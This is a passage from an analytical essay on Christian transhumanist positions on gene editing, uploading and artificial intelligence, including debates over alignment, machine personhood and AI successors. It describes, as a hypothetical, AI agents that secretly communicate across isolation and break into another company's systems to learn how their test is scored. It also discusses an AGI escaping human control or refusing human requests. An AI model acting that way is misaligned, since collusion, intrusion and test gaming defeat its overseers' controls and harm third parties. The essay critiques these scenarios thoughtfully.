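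Permanent standing protects human beings but does not settle which future beings are human. It is also not enough for Redding's argument from the ascension, which is about a body, because a mind without a body could have the same standing.

The second half of the 2017 talk makes this worse. Redding cites the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks the human brain can in principle model any process in the universe. If so, all minds are equal in kind and differ only in processing power and memory. But newborns and people with advanced dementia cannot explain anything, so an equality based on this ability seems to leave them out. It also makes bodies incidental, because if humans are fit to rule creation because they can explain things, Jesus could have left his body behind.

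### An implant, an edited gene and an uploaded mind

Jones would accept a brain implant that treats the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but not one that feeds a person moral directions from an outside agent. Both devices alter the brain, so fixed biology cannot explain the difference. He argues that Christian virtues have to grow through obedience and a response to the Holy Spirit, and that nobody can install them. Gunnell expects brain–computer interfaces to win acceptance as pacemakers and bionic ears did. He shares some of Jones's caution about engineering goodness, and says that trying to eliminate sin genetically would be wishful thinking at best and possibly catastrophic.

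A harder case is an implant that lets a healthy woman search the internet by thought. Stephen Helms Tillery, a neuroscientist who works on prosthetics linked to the nervous system, told Religion News Service that he saw no reason why such devices could not connect people to computers more broadly. Under Jones's test, the verdict would depend on who is in control. The implant is much like a phone if the woman judges for herself what to do with the information, but it is the kind of device Jones rejects if the manufacturer can shift her judgement with a software update. Her permanent standing does not decide the case, since she would matter to God either way.

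A couple might carry a gene that causes Alzheimer's disease in middle age. If doctors corrected it in their embryo, their grandchildren could inherit the correction. Jones quotes the biologist Denis Alexander, who thinks that restoring mutated DNA to its normal sequence might in principle belong to the human task in Genesis. Even someone who believes human biology is fixed could agree, because the change returns the gene to its usual form. That reasoning does not justify rewriting genes to make a child cleverer than any of her ancestors.

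Gunnell wants Christians to guide this technology rather than ban it. He expects screening to lead to adjustment and then to "genetic optimisation", though he also thinks parents would choose badly. He cites research in which intelligent extraverts were more likely to deceive, so a couple who chose a bright, outgoing child might also get a deceitful one. He says that Christians urgently need to decide which uses are justifiable without "defacing the sacredness of humanity", but he does not say what would deface it. He also accepts as valid the worry that inherited changes could harm later generations in ways nobody can foresee. The association values such criticism, he writes, "but not to the extent that progress is hindered", which means that criticism could change how a project is carried out but never stop it.

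Permanent standing helps with one of Jones's fears, that the future will have an enhanced population and an unenhanced one, because it gives Christians a reason to treat both as equals. It does not settle whether the couple should edit the embryo.

Mind uploading would mean scanning a brain and running its memories and patterns of thought on a computer. The critics and the association mostly agree about it. Winyard says Christians regard people as embodied souls, and he objects that uploading would allow one person to exist in several places at once. Jones thinks a purely digital future leaves no room for a resurrected body. *AI and the Afterlife*, from the Christian think tank Theos, calls the idea scientifically and philosophically incoherent. The association says Christian faith centres on bodily resurrection, "not escape from embodiment", and *From San Junipero to Eternity?* finds no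 role for a fleshless future in the association's vision.

Gunnell also doubts whether a mind can move to another substrate, such as silicon. Science has no framework for solving what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes should come with any experience. Without one, Gunnell says, hopes of uploading have no philosophical foundation. This argument shows only that nobody could tell whether uploading had worked, not that it would fail. A program might answer to a dead woman's name and describe her wedding without experiencing anything. Gunnell also lists consciousness and embodiment among the subjects on which Christians and secular transhumanists can "agree to differ" while the science develops, so his objection could lapse if later findings contradicted it.

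Redding's argument about the ascension would still apply. If a human body belongs to God's purpose even in heaven, then even a flawless upload would lack something that matters. This is the association's best reason for rejecting uploading in principle, but the association has not adopted it, and lists as an open question which account of personal identity best fits theology and future science. It has some reason to hesitate, because Christians believe that God will raise people whose bodies decayed centuries ago, so they cannot say that a person survives only as long as the same flesh does. If a company ran two copies of the dead woman's mind, her family could be certain that she still mattered to God without knowing which copy, if either, was her.

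## Artificial intelligence as tool, fellow creature or successor

Unlike an uploaded mind, an artificial intelligence built from scratch would not have begun as a human being, so Christians have to ask what it is for and what they would owe it. The association gives a fairly clear answer on whether AI should serve people, leaves open whether an AI could be a neighbour or a fellow believer, and does not address whether AI may take humanity's place.

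### Serving people

The Christian Transhumanist Association calls AI "a powerful tool and a serious moral challenge" and says people should govern it to promote human flourishing. It hopes that AI will help with care and discovery, but worries that it could also centralise power and obscure who is responsible. In *AI and human flourishing*, the association says that people and institutions remain responsible for the systems they deploy. By this standard, a hospital that let software decide which patients to treat would be responsible for any resulting deaths.

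The association also says that it "is not committed to blanket accelerationism", the view that all AI development should go as fast as possible. This rules out very little and leaves members free to disagree about regulation and about whether AI threatens human survival. Some American evangelical leaders took a firmer position in an open letter to President Trump in May 2025. Peters (2025) reports in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* that they wanted powerful tools that help to cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The association wants to shape the character of such machines and does not ask anyone to stop building them.

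The association sets out its plan for doing so on an undated web page, *Super-Intelligence*, which deals mainly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. It says AGI should always be oriented towards "supporting and improving humanity", and that its effects should be measured and published. The association thinks AGI is unlikely "for a decade or more" because it would need a human-like ability to develop explanations. It adds that most human thought, such as the thought involved in throwing a ball, happens below the level of language, so language models do not think as people do.

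By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they were weaker at open-ended work. The association's forecast could still turn out right, but its point about language gives it little support, because a machine can outperform people without thinking as they do. Chess programs already beat grandmasters this way.

Peters asks which human values AI should be aligned with. The association answers with a set of Christian "archetypes". It takes the term from the psychologist Carl Jung and uses it for ideal figures that evolved along with humanity and that, it believes, God also revealed. It names the Good Shepherd, the Suffering Servant, the Wise King and the heart of Mary, and adds principles such as loving your enemy. In the ISCAST paper, Gunnell leaves the engineering to developers but expects them to use "self-training and self-reflection",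 so that the AGI keeps developing towards the ideal.

A machine modelled on the Suffering Servant would serve people, while one modelled on the Wise King would presumably rule them. Gunnell himself compares the transhumanist wish for an AGI "god" to Israel's "ill-conceived desire for a king" in the Old Testament, and says God wants power to stay decentralised among humans. If he is right, machines should not be modelled on the Wise King.

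### Would a superintelligence be good?

Developers would have less need to instil archetypes if highly intelligent minds were good by nature. In *Playing God*, a talk on what theology can contribute to the debate about AGI, Redding argues for something close to that. He disputes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung attributes the thesis to Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, who treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals, whatever they are. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, might have the goal of curing cancer or of turning the universe into paperclips. Someone would then have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give it goals that people would recognise as good.

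Redding starts with the Trinity. He contrasts it with the Hindu creator, preserver and destroyer, who he says seem to want different things, though he admits that he knows Hinduism from Wikipedia. In Catholic and Orthodox teaching, the Father, Son and Spirit share every action. Redding infers that "intelligence itself is alignment". But the three persons agree because they are one God, so their agreement is no evidence of how a created mind would behave.

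The theologian David Bentley Hart gives him a better argument. Hart thinks that every rational choice depends on an underlying desire for the good, the true and the beautiful, and that this desire is ultimately for God. The better a mind understands the good, the freer it is from whatever distorts its reason, and the more it seeks the good. On this view, a man who gambles away his children's home has failed to see what is good, rather than reasoned well towards an unusual goal.

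However, Hart is describing a rational will that has to know the good, while Bostrom is describing an intelligence that only has to be effective. A machine could be superb at designing viruses without understanding why it is wrong to release them. Redding can decline to call such a machine intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

Redding recognizes that Satan is an awkward case for him, since Christians have often pictured Satan as a brilliant angel who knew God and rebelled. He replies that Satan "is not a superintelligence at all" and is more like a virus or a parasite. He cites N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a sub-personal force, and Dante, whose Satan is trapped in ice frozen by the beating of his own wings. He also quotes the Catholic thinker René Girard, who wrote that Satan has no real being and lives off the being of humankind. Redding considers this a kind of consensus answer,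 but Thomas Aquinas taught that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge. Even if Redding is right about Satan, his reply implies that something without real intelligence can do enormous harm.

Redding then draws on Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which distinguishes an organism's own genes from a parasite's by how they are passed on. A gene for a strong heart is usually passed on only if the animal breeds, so it does well when the animal's other genes do well. A flu virus can leave in a sneeze, so its genes can spread whether or not the patient recovers. Dawkins thought ideas replicate too, and called them memes. Redding also cites the physicist David Deutsch, who says memes can spread in only two ways. Some appeal to people's reason by being true or useful, and others disable that reason. Redding argues that, over time, memes of each kind form alliances with one another.

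He concludes that alignment happens among memes, not minds. He says drives that developers hard-code into an AI will be "mutated away over a few generations", so people should instead draw AIs into "relationships of reason and communication and love and trust".

This second half of the talk is hard to reconcile with the first. If every mind is a battleground between good and bad memes, then intelligence is not the same as alignment, and the bad memes could win even in a brilliant mind. The relationships are necessary only because intelligence is not enough. Dawkins's test is also less comforting when applied to AI. Companies copy and improve the models that sell and score well, so a model's survival depends on sales and scores, which overlap only partly with human welfare.

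In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, Peters (2022) argues that intelligence does not make anyone good. He writes that intelligence, whether innate or gained through technology, "has no built-in moral compass". He ranks love higher because it directs a person towards God, the neighbour and the common good. Redding could reply that Hart builds this love into reason itself, but then the disagreement would mostly be about a word. Peters's usage is clearer for discussing machines because it separates how capable a system is from what it cares about.

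The Christian Transhumanist Association sides with Peters on its own website. It says that "intelligence is not the same as wisdom", and its published position is that intelligence must remain accountable to wisdom, justice and love. This requirement would be unnecessary if intelligence were already aligned with God. The plan to instil archetypes also fits Peters's view, though it is closer to Redding's practical advice than it first appears, because Gunnell expects an AGI to keep training itself and does not propose a fixed list of rules. The association also shares some of Redding's optimism, since it thinks an AGI may conclude for itself that Jesus best represents the Creator and that the most just and compassionate hold true power.

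A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the definition of intelligence. Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of several hundred AI agents and tries to keep them apart. The agents find a way to communicate, and together they break into another company's computers to learn how the test scores them.

Redding could deny that such a break-in would refute him. He could say that the agents are skilful but pursue a score without knowing the good, so they are not intelligent in Hart's sense. He could add that a test is not a relationship of love and trust, and that the agents behave much as his account of parasites would predict. This defence is consistent, but it makes his thesis untestable. Whenever a machine did something terrible, he could say it had not been truly intelligent, so nobody could use the thesis to decide whether to trust the next one.

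Redding's practical advice does not depend on the thesis. In the interview with Peters on Patheos, he says that many people influenced by Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Elon Musk want to control AI with tools of "psychological enslavement". He expects this to backfire because an AGI will learn the techniques and use them on us, or people will use them on one another. He offers a half-joking golden rule: "Do unto others as you would have a super-intelligent AI do unto you". He wants people to set a good example, since nearly everything they do may become training data.

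That is sensible up to a point, but he makes control sound crueller than it has to be. Restricting a system's internet access is not torture, and it doesn't have to imply distrust, since a church can trust its treasurer completely and still audit the books.

### Could a machine be a neighbour or a believer?

Talk of loving an AI makes most sense if there is someone there to love. The Christian Transhumanist Association expects members to disagree about whether a future AI could be a neighbour "in any meaningful sense". It also leaves open how churches should talk about a machine's moral status, meaning whether its interests count for their own sake. Secular transhumanists took a position earlier, in a 1998 declaration that, according to ISCAST, called for the wellbeing of "all sentience", including any future artificial intellects.

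Benek went much further than the association while he chaired its board. In February 2015 he told Zoltan Istvan, who was writing for Gizmodo, "I don't see Christ's redemption limited to human beings." He said it extended to "all of creation, even AI", and that people should encourage an autonomous AI to take part in Christ's redemptive purposes.

People then asked Benek whether he really thought he could convert computers. In *All Christians Believe in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he replied that he meant a self-aware creature that could reason and feel love or sadness, not Siri or a robot vacuum cleaner. He argued that humans are themselves artificial intelligence, because God existed first and made them. In a later keynote, he preferred the phrase "alternative intelligence".

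Benek's argument is a useful answer to the claim that no made thing could matter to God, since Christians believe that God made humans too. But it doesn't show that things made by humans can have the same relationship with God. He also confuses helping to redeem the world with being redeemed. He reasons that because AI could help to make the world better, redemption is not limited to humans, but an ambulance also helps to make the world better, and people don't think ambulances need redemption. His belief that God will restore dead pets is more relevant, though being restored would not make a pet a believer.

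Calvin Mercer, a professor of religion and another of the association's academic advisers, makes a more careful case. Mercer (2020), in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, starts from a dispute in the early church. God's covenant with Abraham required circumcision, and some Christians wanted Gentile converts to undergo it. Paul angrily refused, because he believed that God puts people right with himself by grace, through faith, and that this requires no change to the body. The church therefore accepted a kind of believer that many of its members had thought it should exclude, and Mercer thinks it could do the same for transhuman and posthuman beings.

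Mercer argues that artificial beings could be God's creatures, using Philip Hefner's idea of humans as created co-creators, through whom God goes on creating. God might use people to make other species, "perhaps more-advanced" ones. Mercer counts cyborgs, superintelligences and uploaded minds among these species. He also recalls Pope Francis's remark that he would baptise Martians if they asked.

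Under Mercer's conditions, the new beings would have to be consistent with the Bible and the historic creeds. Theologians would have to work out whether the beings had free will, whether they were fallen and, if so, what kind of incarnation could save them. He concedes that a sentient robot is "a far cry" from a Gentile, who was "unquestionably human".

That concession limits the argument from Paul more than Mercer acknowledges. Paul dropped a bodily requirement because Gentiles could already have faith, but whether a machine can have faith is the point in dispute. The precedent does show that Christians should not turn a machine away merely because its body is unfamiliar.

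Suppose a care-home robot trained on thousands of sermons recites the Nicene Creed and asks the chaplain to baptise it. With that training, it would probably find the right words whether or not it believed them. The chaplain can use Mercer's conditions to decide what to ask, but she has no way to check the answers. Churches may have other motives for saying yes. Peters quotes Laura Ammon and Randall Reed, who suggest that churches with falling membership may see an advantage in admitting AIs.

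For Peters, the deciding factor is whether a machine has a self that forms its own intentions and acts on them. He thinks present systems lack one. If a machine self did emerge, people might have to treat it as an end and not merely as a means. They may prevent a nonhuman neighbour from ever existing if they confine AI to being a tool, but they may become slavers if they create such a being and then force it to serve them.

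The association wants AGI always to support humanity, and it also wants people to take machine agency seriously. Both are possible while AI is only a tool. If an AI became a neighbour, it might still serve people gladly, as Christians believe they should serve one another, but it could also refuse. The association would then have to decide whether an AGI may refuse a human request or give up its work for humanity altogether, a dilemma it has not faced.

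### Could AI take humanity's place?

An AI successor would be an artificial being that took humanity's leading place in the future, whether or not humans survived alongside it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls people who want this "AI successionists" and describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor".

In its published position on AI and its two pages on the subject, the association does not say whether such a successor would be acceptable. Nor does Redding in *Playing God* or his interview with Peters. Gunnell comes closest to raising the question in the ISCAST paper, where he asks whether Christians would go on supporting science and technology if they led to "the elimination of humanity in favour of some posthuman species", including a silicon-based intelligence. He then moves on to Francis Bacon and never answers directly.

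Most of what the association says implies that AI should not replace humanity. An AGI that eliminated people could not be "supporting and improving humanity", and anyone who accepts the call to join in God's work against death could hardly welcome human extinction. The affirmation refers to growing into "our identity as humans". Gunnell lists managing the risk of AGI among the aims that Christians and secular transhumanists share.

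Other remarks give more support to the idea of a successor. Mercer can imagine God creating a more advanced species through human hands, though he does not say that it should replace us. Gunnell says he shares Bostrom's concern about AGI as an existential risk. Redding ends *Playing God* by saying that people should uplift intelligence itself because it is part of the path towards God. A successionist could accept this and add that machines will be more intelligent than people.

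Gunnell is also surprisingly calm about an AGI that escapes human control. He thinks it would probably discover that the universe was created, and might then recognise Jesus as the creator's most likely representative. He repeats a conjecture by Mark Russell, a board member, that AGI will be "the greatest evangelist ever". Even if an AGI did convert, that would be poor evidence that humans were safe or would keep power, because Christians who sincerely worshipped Jesus have conquered and enslaved other people.

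People might try to avoid replacement by joining their minds to machines. The Christian Transhumanist Association expects that brain–computer interfaces could produce a "hybrid human superintelligence", but warns that humans tend to fight and to seek power unethically. Gunnell says the results could differ greatly depending on whose brains were connected. If a few enhanced people ruled everyone else, people of human descent would still control the future, but their rule would violate the association's commitment to broad human flourishing.

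Peters has taken a clearer position on replacement than the association has. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, he responds to an ethicist who cautiously supports using AI to enhance humanity and even to generate a posthuman species. Peters worries that if dignity came to depend on excellence, a superior machine would outrank ordinary people. He prefers to keep the inherited belief that every person has dignity regardless of ability. This belief protects people from being treated as worthless but leaves open who should be in charge.

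Even kind rule by an AGI could conflict with the association's theology. Suppose an AGI cures diseases, prevents wars and gives everyone a comfortable life, but after two generations people no longer make any important decisions. Nobody has died to make way for it, and it could fairly be said to support and improve humanity. But the association reads the image of God largely as a task, tending and developing creation, and the AGI now does nearly all of it. Redding would also have good reason to object, because his argument that Jesus kept his human body in heaven rests partly on God's promise to put humans, not angels, in charge of the world to come.
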